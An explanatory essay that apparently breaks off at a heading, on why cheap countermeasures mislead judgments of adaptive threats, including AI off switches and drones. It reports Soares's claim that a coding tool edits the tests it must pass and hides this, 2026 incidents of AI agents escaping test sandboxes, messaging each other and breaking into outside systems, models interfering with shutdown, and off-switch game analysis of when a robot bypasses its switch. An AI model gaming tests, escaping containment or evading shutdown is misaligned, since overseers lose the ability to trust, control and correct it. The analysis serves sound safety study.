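# Why simple fixes mislead people judging AI threats that adapt

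## What is a cheap countermeasure, and what does it mean for a threat to adapt?

A cheap countermeasure is a defense that costs little compared with the harm it is meant to prevent, such as a door lock or a spam filter. In debates about artificial intelligence, the usual examples are an off switch for a dangerous system, a mask against facial recognition, a net against drones, and a filter on what a chatbot reads or writes. Some of these work well, but problems arise when people treat a countermeasure's existence as a reason to stop worrying about the threat. This is the cheap-fix dismissal, the argument that a threat is minor because a cheap countermeasure would stop it.

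The defender is whoever uses the countermeasure, and the attacker is whoever it is meant to stop. Neither term is a moral judgment. If a protester hides from a police camera, the protester is the defender and the police are the attacker.

### The argument and its missing premises

The dismissal has a simple form. The threat needs X to do harm; a cheap measure blocks X; so the threat is minor. X might be electricity, a clear view of a face, or an open door. Both stated premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because the argument leans on four more premises that people rarely say aloud:

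- The measure is in place before the harm occurs.
- Its coverage (the share of people, places or systems that it actually protects) is high enough.
- People will really use it.
- No affordable route leads around it.

Suppose the burglars on a street come in through front doors. A good lock stops them there, but some households buy one only after a break-in, some never buy one, and a tenant may prop the door open for deliveries. The burglars can also adapt by going in through the kitchen window.

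A planner can check timing, coverage and use fairly simply, by looking at delivery dates, counting doors and walking down the street to see whether the locks are used. It is harder to check whether the window is safe, because fitting the lock can change the answer. Burglars had little reason to try the window before the door was locked, so a record of past burglaries would make windows look safe. Some route around a defense nearly always exists (a burglar could dig a tunnel), so what matters is whether a route is easy enough to be worth taking.

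If all four premises hold, the dismissal is a perfectly good argument, and some threats really are minor because a cheap fix exists.

### Floods and burglars

A flood is a static threat. Water will run around the end of a wall that is too short, but an engineer can find the low spot on a contour map beforehand, and finding it does not change where the water will go. A burglar is an adaptive attacker, one who learns about a defense and changes methods in response.

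Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, based a critique of US counterterrorism planning on this difference. The method they criticized multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. They accept this kind of analysis for earthquakes and tornadoes but offer a counterexample for terrorism. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too unlikely to succeed. The attacker then carries out the middle one, so the two attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero.

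Keeping the ranking secret would not solve the problem, as their longer example shows. An attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides know that an attack has a 60% chance of success at the easier port and a 30% chance at the harder one. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender's budget can cut that toll to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the plan for the easier port would work, and goes to the harder port if it would not, which happens 40% of the time. Splitting the budget then saves an expected 576,000 lives, while protecting only the easier port, which seems the obvious choice, saves 540,000.

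The gap is modest, and the numbers are invented. Brown and Cox also note that if the attacker's research can change the odds only slightly, concentrating on the easier port is right after all. So the best defense depends on what the attacker is able to learn, which the standard formula doesn't include.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew a similar distinction in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968). He contrasted telephone networks and express railways, whose main obstacles are terrain, storms and earthquakes, with military systems, whose success depends on the decisions of hostile governments. He also recommended estimating when a measure will stop being enough, a habit that advocates of cheap fixes could borrow. In the early 1950s, American planners designed a deterrent that relied partly on warning of an incoming attack. They said at the time that they expected warning to lose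 its decisive importance in the early 1960s, once attacking vehicles became much faster.

### Four ways a threat can adapt

In the familiar kind of adaptation, a human attacker changes method, as the burglar does. A fraudster whose emails stop arriving, for example, rewrites them. To adapt this way, an attacker needs intent and some sign of what went wrong.

An AI system might also adapt in pursuit of its own goals. If it can plan, and a safeguard blocks one of those goals, its plan can include a way around the safeguard even if no human wants that. Much of the argument over whether people could simply unplug a dangerous system depends on this possibility.

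A threat can also adapt through retraining. A company whose face recognition software fails on covered faces can add covered faces to the training data. Its engineers may only want fewer errors and have no interest in any particular mask wearer, but the mask still protects less than it did, and the wearer isn't notified.

Institutions also adapt, usually slowly. A legislature can ban a countermeasure that still works technically. The mask still hides the face, but wearing it now brings a fine, and the ban applies to everyone in the jurisdiction at once.

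The field's usual terms fit some of these cases better than others. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) follows engineering tradition in tying safety to unintentional harm and security to intentional harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that security work mostly assumes an adversary, while much safety work studies accidents without one. An AI system that works around a restriction doesn't fit neatly into either category, because no person intends harm, yet the system's behavior responds to the defense. Retraining is hard to classify for the same reason. When judging a cheap countermeasure, whether the threat will change in response matters more than whether anyone is malicious.

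### Who moves first, and who knows what

The order of moves means which side must commit first and which can respond after seeing the other's choice. Defenders usually commit first. A lock maker, for example, settles the design before the lock ships, and burglars then have years to study it.

Moving first need not put a defender at a disadvantage. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied models in which a defender spreads limited guards over many targets and an attacker watches before choosing one. The defender commits to a set of odds and draws each day's schedule at random, so an attacker who watches for months can learn the odds but still does not know where the guards will be on a given day. Los Angeles International Airport used software based on such models to plan police checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service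 used a similar system to assign marshals to flights.

Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with a small abstract game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same moment, the leader always does better with a than with b. The follower can work that out, so it plays c and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead visibly commits to a fair coin toss between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. The model assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the follower plays d and the leader expects the average of 3 and 2, which is 2.5. Under that assumption, a leader who can commit to probabilities never does worse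 than in the simultaneous game, because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used there.

The result assumes that the defender can randomize and knows what the attacker wants, and the second assumption is often optimistic. A cheap countermeasure that works identically in every copy, such as one filter shipped to every customer, lacks the benefit of randomization, so an attacker who beats it once has good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. But some attackers never get a good look at the defense. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of undercover officers, who are hard to observe.

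In security, the standard assumption about what an attacker knows comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, so long as the key stays secret. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version: "The enemy knows the system." Designers can still keep a design secret, but they should not count on that secrecy, because an army can replace a stolen key overnight and cannot so easily replace its whole method of encryption.

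The principle affects how researchers should test a defense. A static test runs the defense against a fixed set of attacks that nobody designed to beat it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense and designs attacks against it. Researchers can measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defense, with either test, and the two rates can differ enormously. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite Kerckhoffs when they argue that tests of language model defenses should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This standard is deliberately harsh, and many real attackers fall short of it. A low rate on a static test is still informative, but only about attacks that existed before the defense did.

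### Displacement

Displacement happens when an attacker switches to another route or target after a defense blocks one. It can badly distort a measurement, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts by route A, all of which would succeed without a defense. A defense stops 95 of them, so anyone measuring route A will report a 95% reduction in successful attacks. But the attackers also have a route B, which the defense does not affect and which works 60% of the time. They ignored it before because route A worked better. If they all switch to route B, 60 attempts will succeed, so the actual reduction is 40%.

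Improving the defense on route A from 95% to 99% would now achieve nothing, since nobody is using route A. If only half the attackers switch, losses are 32.5, with 2.5 from route A and 30 from route B. If route B costs twice as much per attempt and the attackers' budget is fixed, they can afford only 50 attempts, of which 30 succeed. That cuts losses by 70%, partly by raising the attackers' costs. Even the 40% cut when every attacker switches might be a bargain for a cheap measure, though it is much less than 95%.

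Kahn and Mann (1957) used the same reasoning in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a memorandum the two RAND Corporation analysts wrote for the US Air Force. They imagined a town surrounded by a swamp, with a single road across it. A fort on the road is a decent defense, because an enemy must either attack the fort or cross the swamp. Then somebody builds another road. The fort looks as strong as ever, but it is now "almost useless (at least by itself)". Kahn and Mann expected the defenders to keep trusting it anyway.

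They did not want to abandon the fort, though, because keeping it up costs little and the enemy may be foolish enough to attack it. They also separated weak spots that an enemy can choose to exploit from those that depend on luck. Poor air defense in bad weather, for example, matters less if the enemy cannot choose the weather. And where switching is expensive or inconvenient for the enemy, the defender can claim some credit for forcing the switch. In another passage of the memorandum, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, they assume that the enemy knows everything and recommend a defense that leaves the enemy's two options equally attractive, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. In the example above, that would mean moving money from route A to route B until the enemy had no reason to prefer either.

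Airport security is a real example. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programs, summarizes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of five studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. Hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, while other attacks, such as bombings and hostage taking, rose by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are weak evidence about airports today. Counting incidents also gives a bombing and a hijacking equal weight.

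Attackers do not always swap one method for another, however. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that some methods of attack were substitutes and others were complements, which tend to rise and fall together. Blocking a method that has complements can therefore reduce those attacks too. By contrast, Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on them but led to more assassinations of officials and soldiers outside the walls.

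The evidence on ordinary crime is more favorable to defenders. In CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a review from a British security research center, 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement found some sign of it. Of the 33 that looked for the opposite, a fall in crime at places or times the measure did not target, 30 found it. Finding some displacement also doesn't mean that all the crime moved, and the crime that moves may be smaller or less serious than the crime the measure prevented.

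It is unclear how far this applies to determined attackers. Many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish cause, and most of the displacement they found was a change of location. CREST found only a handful of cases in which offenders changed tactics or targets, and it warns that researchers know far less about those shifts. They matter most for crimes such as terrorism, where choosing targets and tactics is a large part of the planning.

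## Who has answered AI warnings with a simple fix, and what did they claim?

People were discussing the off switch as an answer to dangerous machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He mainly argued that digital computers could reasonably be described as brains, but he also considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people do. He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

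Turing granted, for the sake of argument, that people could switch the machines off, but he didn't use this to dismiss the worry. He thought something uncomfortable would remain, though in the sentence about the switch it was more a blow to human pride than a physical danger.

### Wiener and the man in the street

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against a dismissal of warnings about machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attributes it to "the man in the street", who reasons that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it, so people must always be able to interfere with a machine they made. This reasoning was sound for most machines of the time. The maker of a loom knows what it will do, and anyone standing beside it can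 see when it goes wrong.

Wiener's objection began with some checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but said the machine could finish its task long before they understood it.

Stopping a machine in time therefore requires both a working control and knowing when to use it. Wiener compared lacking that knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. With a fast machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His most everyday example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Although the off switch works throughout, the owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should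 have stopped six months earlier.

Norbert Wiener returned to the subject in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). He had often heard the claim that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off when they like. He again answered that people need to know that the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee that they will.

An owner who counted the stock every Friday would have caught the problem early, so Wiener's argument is strongest where a machine acts faster than people can follow or does damage they can't see. He also assumed that the machine would not resist, and resistance would be a further problem.

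### Unplug it, or keep it offline

In 2016, President Barack Obama joked in an interview with *Wired* that somebody should stay close to the power cord and yank it out when trouble started. The same year, the software engineer Grady Booch told a TED audience not to fear superintelligent AI, and remarked near the end of his talk that people can always unplug the machines. Neither man relied much on this fix, since Obama was joking and Booch mainly argued that engineers would teach such systems human values as they built them.

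Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a fuller case for containment at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). He argued that today's systems predict the next word and do not choose their own objectives, and that the alarming stories depend on discoveries nobody has made. If superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) arrived, he thought people could contain it, partly by using AI to control AI. He drew a red line at the point where a system begins to improve itself, and expected serious regulation there. If developers failed to shape the technology around human values, he said, "we should stop and regulate it".

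In the debate, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, said that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code sometimes edits the tests its code is supposed to pass. He said that when the user objects, the tool agrees, tries again, and may edit the tests again while hiding it better. Schmidt's fix was to tell the system that it has to do all the steps, and he said it would then follow them. Soares replied, "Sometimes," and Schmidt asked him to trust that it would. Neither said how often the instruction works, though anyone with a coding tool could test it in an afternoon.

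Soares also recalled that people used to tell him nobody would be dumb enough to put a dangerous AI on the internet, and later that nobody would be dumb enough to train one to run autonomously. (The museum's transcript attributes these lines to Schmidt, but the speaker is evidently Soares.) He didn't name the people who said this, so we can't tell how common the view was. Still, companies now sell AI agents that work online with little supervision. Keeping a system offline may be a decent countermeasure, but it makes the system less useful, which gave developers a strong reason not to do it. Of the four missing premises, the weak one here was that people would use the measure.

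The debate's moderator, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, has publicly shifted his position. At an earlier technology conference, he accepted that AI needed some checks and balances but dismissed the idea of mechanized overlords dominating the world, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*. His argument partly presumed that society would ultimately reject misinformation. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* later reported that he had called for an international treaty banning superintelligence, saying "nobody should build it". He hasn't quite retracted his earlier view, since a treaty is also a way for society to respond, but a treaty requires governments to act before superintelligence exists, which is much more demanding than trusting the public to deal with the problem.

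### The Slaughterbots dispute

The best-documented argument over a simple fix is about *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released it in November 2017 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the film, palm-sized drones carry small explosive charges and use facial recognition to find and kill particular people. Terrorists soon get the drones, and mass killings follow. The filmmakers wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. *Drone Swarms*, a study for the US Air Force, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

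Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had earlier led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but said it failed as an argument for a ban. He did not call the technology impossible. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an essay by the Baylor University engineer Robert J. Marks, reproduces the four assumptions that Scharre rejected:

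- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He disputed the second, writing that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones. He added that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

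Scharre claimed that if an enemy country built enough drones to wipe out a city, there would be "a run on chicken wire". He did not expect people to put up wire against occasional small attacks. His claim is stronger than the usual version of the dismissal because it includes a reason why coverage would rise when it was needed. He did not say that drone attacks were a minor problem, and he thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already too widespread to stop. But he denied that terrorists would get such weapons in the numbers and quality shown in the film.

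Marks enthusiastically endorsed the chicken wire and called the film's producers "untutored Chicken Littles". He argued more broadly that military history is a series of countermeasures: radar was developed to detect aircraft, and stealth to evade radar. He concluded that the United States should keep developing military AI, with "never-ending vigilance". The history supports that conclusion fairly well, but it also counts against the idea that the wire would settle the matter, since stealth was developed because radar worked.

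Russell replied to Scharre's objections point by point within six weeks, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Their main concern was scale. Autonomous weapons don't need a person to operate each one, so a large attack with them doesn't require many people, as it would with ordinary weapons. *Drone Swarms* quotes Russell as saying that such weapons become weapons of mass destruction by their nature, since an attacker can launch any number of them.

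If that is right, two of Scharre's four objections are somewhat weaker. No government has to set out to build a weapon of mass destruction, because a large enough stock of small weapons would serve as one. Terrorists would also need less skill at coordination if software did the coordinating. The scale argument weakens the other two objections much less. Nets over every window could still block ten times as many drones, and a government may still manage to guard its arsenal.

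The two sides mostly agreed about the engineering. Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that arms control campaigners expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years, while roboticists told him "18 months, tops". He says all the component technologies existed by 2015.

Scharre answered his four critics in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He wrote that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but expected very different futures because they disagreed about politics and how human institutions react to technology. He pointed to recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and another with three remote-controlled boats against a tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more of these attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, but did not think it likely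 that such groups could cause mass destruction.

A test of chicken wire would not have settled the dispute. Scharre expected governments and the public to react strongly and soon enough to keep small attacks from growing into large ones. The film's makers doubted this and wanted a treaty first. Neither side could cite a clear precedent.

In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, published by the Modern War Institute, Zachary Kallenborn argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction because they could pass any casualty threshold. Choussat (2026) was still warning of miniature autonomous weapons and the limits of counterdrone technology in July 2026, after years of war had given both sides of the argument far more evidence about nets and jammers.

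### "Just wear a mask"

The suggestion that people could just wear a mask to defeat face-hunting drones or surveillance cameras seems to be mostly an informal remark, with no standard written version or well-known expert behind it. It also has an obvious flaw as an answer to the film, because Marks describes the drones as searching for a face "or a characteristic of the target", and a mask does little against a drone that is searching for a uniform.

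A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a forum post from about 2020, gave a better version of the simple fix. The commenter argued that attacks would be limited even if nobody prepared, because small drones have short ranges and quickly run out of power, the first explosions would alert everyone nearby, and most people are inside a building or vehicle at any given time. If the threat became serious, towns could put light covers over sidewalks and people could carry helmets, umbrellas or cricket bats, though they would mostly stay indoors. The commenter conceded that nobody would live like this in ordinary peacetime but thought that people adapt well under bombardment. Attackers could use larger drones to break through barriers, but this would make the operation more expensive and complex.

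The post's author called this highly speculative, saying it assumed that offensive drones would improve only a little and that somebody would be willing and able to protect every soft target. The author added that even if it all went well, people would have to spend heavily on equipment and live in great fear. The commenter answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should imagine better defenses too.

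That is a fair point, but staying indoors is easy for an hour and very hard for a month, so whether it counts as an easy countermeasure depends on how long the threat lasts. The author thought that smaller states building or buying such weapons posed a far greater risk of mass casualties than a terrorist group did, and believed the commenter agreed.

### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments like these tend to run together three different claims:

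1. A particular fix works today.
2. Society will find fixes as threats appear.
3. People can therefore ignore the threat.

Engineers can test the first by hanging up some wire and flying a drone at it. If the wire works, they will know that it stops that drone, but not what next year's drone will do or how many doorways have wire.

The second is a forecast about people and institutions, and it can be quite reasonable. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defends a version of it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which the leading AI system rapidly gains overwhelming economic and destructive power. Buterin objects that everyone else's capabilities, including their defenses, stay roughly the same in the scenario, even though medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that a world that can do this should also be much better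 at protecting itself. He acknowledges that his arguments become more compelling the longer the transition takes, and he expects it to take longer than it does in the scenario.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be lethal, challenged this kind of optimism in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, though he said he had not yet read Buterin's essay. If defensive AI stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The lack of one product doesn't disprove a forecast about a whole society, and a late defense may still be a good one. But his question is still useful to ask any optimist, because "society will find a fix" leaves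 open whether the fix comes before the harm or several years into it.

Suppose a new weapon will arrive in three years and a defense against it takes two years to build. A government that starts now will be ready a year early, while one that waits for the first attack will leave its people exposed for two years. Society finds a fix in both countries, so the second claim comes true in both, but only the first government is right to be calm when the weapon arrives.

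The third claim also doesn't follow because, in most of these accounts, society finds the fix only when people are worried. Scharre's run on chicken wire starts when the public is frightened of an enemy's arsenal. Marks wants constant vigilance. Schmidt expected regulation of self-improving AI because people like him and Soares would be talking about the danger. If the public accepted the third claim, much of the pressure that was supposed to produce the fix would disappear.

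Few of the people named here make the third claim outright. Scharre expected more drone attacks, and Schmidt wanted a point at which humanity would decide what to allow. The unqualified claim comes mainly from Wiener's man in the street and from people who repeat the chicken wire fix without the conditions Scharre attached to it.

The inference sometimes holds when somebody else has a reason to keep working on the problem. For example, most people can safely give spam very little thought because email providers would lose customers if they stopped updating their filters.

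## Can a dangerous AI system just be unplugged?

Often it can. When a model runs only in its developer's data centers, the developer can stop it, and in July 2026 two leading AI companies began halting tests on the same day they realized that something had gone wrong. But pulling the plug is only part of the job. People have to:

1. notice that the system is dangerous,
2. decide to switch it off,
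3. reach every copy of it, and
4. bear the cost of doing without it.

Pulling the plug solves the problem of reaching the machine, if there is only one, but shutting down a dangerous AI system also takes other steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four steps, including reaching every copy, and that each has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The whole shutdown then succeeds 66% of the time. A plug that always reached every copy would raise this only to 73%, because the other three steps could still fail.

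The steps also affect one another. If switching a system off would be expensive, people will want more evidence before doing it, and the system may spread to more machines while they wait.

### Six properties that defeat the plug

In 2023, officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered with six properties that make a system hard to shut down, a quality he called "un-unpluggability". He mostly set aside whether a machine would have a motive to resist, because a system can be hard to switch off without one. For example, governments hesitate to let a large bank fail, and gardeners struggle to get rid of an invasive weed.

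| Property | How it defeats the plug | Does it need a capable or hostile AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in power | People have no time to react | No, since a company can roll a system out very quickly, though an AI that improved itself could be faster still |
| Imperceptibility | People see the power or the danger too late | No, though a system that hid its aims would make it worse |
| Robustness | Other machines take over when one stops | No, engineers build this in on purpose |
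| Dependence | Switching off hurts people who rely on the system | No |
| Defense | The system fights back, for example by hacking or persuasion | Mostly yes, though human owners can also defend a system in court |
| Expansion | Copies spread faster than people can remove them | Only if it spreads by itself, since people copy software too |

Most of the table applies to ordinary software. Robustness is the clearest example. Engineers consider it a serious fault if one broken part can bring down a whole service, so they arrange for other machines to take over. A well-built online service will therefore survive someone pulling out a power cord, which is what Obama jokingly recommended. The service's owner can normally still shut it down by ordering all the machines to stop. Redundancy becomes a serious obstacle when the owner has lost control or doesn't want to stop the service.

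Sourbut noted that developers have commercial reasons to want AI systems that are fast and robust and that people depend on, whereas a system with its own goals would benefit more from concealment, defense and expansion. He expected dependence to cause the first practical problems, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as money.

### Noticing and deciding

In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) left the test environments meant to contain them. The companies' accounts show how long each step took.

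OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on May 12, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. A team at the company saw some of these messages in late May and found that the agents had internet access they should not have had. In early July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. Security staff closed one route out, rebuilt the service and let testing resume, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Agents then found new routes out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

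Sixty-eight days after the first message, a security alert on July 19 set off a wider investigation. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that same day and later quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model involved.

Anthropic found a similar gap when it checked its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on July 23, saw signs of trouble, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

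OpenAI's agents worked around the controls on their environment, but Anthropic's models had internet access because of a setup mistake, and their instructions wrongly told them that they had none. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and says that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Both companies were also testing models with fewer safeguards than their customers get, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In August, Stokel-Walker reported another case in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online.

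In the two companies' cases, the off switch worked, but people were slow to see that they needed it, much as Wiener had feared with fast machines. The machines' speed explains only part of the delay. An OpenAI team had seen warning signs seven weeks before the alert, and the company already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

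That makes noticing look like the step where a developer can gain the most for the least money. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. It also has a written rule for deciding whether to pause. When one of the most severe alerts arrives, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since doubt leads to a pause. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdown for severe problems fully automatic.

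Thirty minutes is a fast response for a committee, but it may be too slow to contain an agent. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package that was online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Switching off a model doesn't recall what it has already sent out or secure the passwords it has taken.

A government would have more trouble deciding what to unplug than a company looking at its own logs. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack before shaping an international response. Officials who can't tell a runaway program from a hostile state don't know whose systems to shut down, and a wrong guess could start a different crisis.

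People may also understand the danger and still not shut the system down. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer points out that plans relying on human shutdown require people to judge correctly whether to stop the system and then act on that judgment, even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

### Would a machine leave its switch alone?

An AI system might also plan a way around the off switch, or around any other safeguard that blocks its goals. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. In experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms while trying to finish a task, but researchers disagree about whether the models tend toward self-preservation or were merely confused by conflicting instructions.

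In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out what kind of goal would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering a plan worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know U for certain. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

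A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, or on average E[max(U, 0)], where E means the expected value given the robot's beliefs. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is choose between acting and switching itself off on the basis of the average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The first quantity is never smaller than the second:

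E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

It is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot information about U, and free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The last row of the table covers a human who makes the wrong choice with probability e.

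| What the robot does | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Waits for a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

Waiting for a human who is never wrong doubles the value, from 4 to 8. If the human is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting only if e is below 1/3. A human who is wrong 25% of the time is still worth waiting for, because waiting is worth 5. If the human is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2, and the robot does better by its own standards if it bypasses the switch.

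The threshold depends heavily on how sure the robot is. Suppose it thinks the plan is good with probability 0.99. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should wait only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. Few people meet that standard. If the robot is completely certain that the plan is good, any chance of human error makes it bypass the switch. An overconfident robot, the kind people most need to stop, would act the same way as one with good reason to be sure.

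A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed, the human errs less when more is at stake. The human allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value to the human and a larger β means the human is less reliable. With β set to 10 in the example above, the human wrongly stops the good plan 27% of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting is worth.

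Keeping the off switch is not always the right answer either. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off button. Making machines very unsure of what people want doesn't solve the problem, because too much doubt makes them less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions they can choose from. A developer under commercial pressure may well prefer a more confident machine.

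The 2025 follow-up paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a robot that learns the human's preferences from what the human communicates. It again shows that the robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable the switch.

The original game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human and lacks only knowledge of what that is. It also assumes that there is only one decision, and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

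The result is therefore best read as a design goal. It describes a kind of machine that would have a reason to accept shutdown, but gives no method for training one or checking whether a finished model is one. Conitzer similarly notes that developers may have to teach any objective through imperfect training, and that a system may look right in every test but behave differently elsewhere.

Conitzer's own proposal is to give an AI the main goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. Developers would put the AI inside a deliberately weak inner barrier, with an off button just beyond it and a much stronger barrier outside that. A system too weak to reach the button would do the useful work, while one capable enough to be worrying would break through the inner barrier and switch itself off.

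He lists many ways this could go wrong. The AI might do damage while trying to reach the button, or make large changes in the world to ensure that it stays off. Human behavior is at least as awkward a problem. If an expensive system kept switching itself off, its owners might strengthen the inner barrier until the shutdowns stopped, disabling the safety mechanism because it had worked.

### Reaching every copy

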